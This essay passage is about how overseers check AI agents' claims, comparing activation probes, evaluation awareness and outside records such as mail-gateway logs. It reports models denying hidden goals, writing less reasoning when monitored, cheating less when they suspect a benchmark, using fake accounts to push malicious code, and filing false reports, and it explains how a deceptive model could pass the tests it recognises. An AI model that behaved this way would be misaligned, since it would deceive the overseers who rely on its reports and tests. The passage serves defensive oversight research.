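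The team also compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts were indistinguishable, but a probe told the models apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. No outside record could show whether a model has such a goal until the model acts on it.

These probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes are false. They don't detect intent to deceive or true statements that mislead, so even a perfect probe would not have flagged the recommendation of Norvale that left out the surcharges.

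Probes can also fail badly on unfamiliar material. On the same dataset, one of the contest organisers' probes scored 0.99 on Qwen and 0.48 on Nemotron. EleutherAI later examined five simple probes, and each gave lies lower suspicion scores than honest answers on at least one dataset. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that some earlier probes fail when models play characters who get facts wrong. FAR.AI acknowledges that probes may generalise less well than text judges, which start with broad knowledge of the world.

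Probing also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents an agent over the internet usually doesn't have. So the company depends on the developer to run the probe and report the result honestly, but it can read its own mail gateway's log.

### When a model suspects a test

Overseers often judge a model by how it behaves in tests, but models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one UK AISI test, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching.

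A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's review linked suspicion of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. But the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate was 57% without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative and comes from a single artificial environment, but anyone who saw only Fable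 5.2's 7% rate would have underestimated its rate without the line nearly fivefold.

In the extreme case, a deceptive model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. It passes every test it recognises, as an honest model would, so passing such a test has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, as when Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

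The gateway logs the emails an agent sends whether or not the agent suspects a test, so the log settles a claim about how many it sent in a real job. A random sample of real jobs, drawn after the agent has finished them, also gives a fair estimate of how often its reports are false. Benchmarks with planted defects are less reliable, because an agent that recognises the benchmark may take unusual care.

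Comparing claims with the finished work can expose a lie even within a test. At first peralice thought the automatic graders had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because its explanations sounded honest. But the numbers in its code were slightly different from the ones it had described, and the differences mattered.

### Cheap signals and true labels

An overseer can use quicker methods, such as probes, to decide which claims to check. Suppose 100 of the freight agent's 10,000 reports are false, and the company has time to compare about 500 with the gateway's log. A random 500 would include about five false reports. If a probe flags 70% of false reports and 4% of true ones, the company would find 70 false reports by checking the 466 flagged. The log would show that the other 396 are true, so each false alarm would take one lookup. Thirty false reports would remain among the 9,534 without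 a flag, and the company would need more than 900 random checks of those to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combines probes with monitors that need more compute in a similar way. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Simpler filters can work too. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan picked out. The search found the four break-ins Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

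Records can also improve the detectors. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that about 25 researchers voted nearly unanimously that a lie-detection study must explain how it establishes whether a model is really lying. This is hard to establish from text alone. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, about a quarter changed, and in a small check GPT-5 agreed with a human on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the kind of lie.

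The gateway's log provides a firmer label. If the log contradicts a report, and the transcript shows that the agent had seen the error messages, the case can go into the training data as a probable lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly base their labels on statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool result. An outside record also protects against a harness that has altered the result.

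The same cases can show how many lies a detector misses. For a fair test, the overseer should keep whole categories of claim, such as all claims about payments, out of the detector's training data, because detectors tend to do well on the kinds of lie they were trained on.

Records can't be used to label lies about phone calls or motives, the lies an overseer most needs a detector for. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were trained mainly on contradictions with visible facts and still detected false denials of a hidden goal, so some transfer is possible. Hopkins and colleagues found much less transfer, using a different method and fewer examples. Nobody has yet shown that a detector trained on emails and payments would catch an invented phone call.

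### Acting before the harm

The best argument for judging the model itself is that outside records often come too late. If the freight agent emails the company's price list to a competitor, the gateway's records can prove it, but the company can't get the list back. A monitor that read the plan in the agent's reasoning could have blocked the email. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) gives preventing harm as a main purpose of monitoring, which can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review in time.

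Detection can be slow even when the evidence exists. One of the four break-ins Anthropic reported took place in January 2026. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

An overseer can sometimes check the record before an action takes place. Before the bank releases a payment to Norvale, the company can compare the account number with one that Norvale confirmed by phone last year. This works if the record already exists and the action can wait. A monitor's alarm can also pause an action while somebody checks the record, so that a false alarm causes an hour's delay instead of a cancelled shipment. When an action can't be undone and no record could show in time whether the AI's claim is true, the overseer has to accept the monitor's error rate or leave that action to a person.
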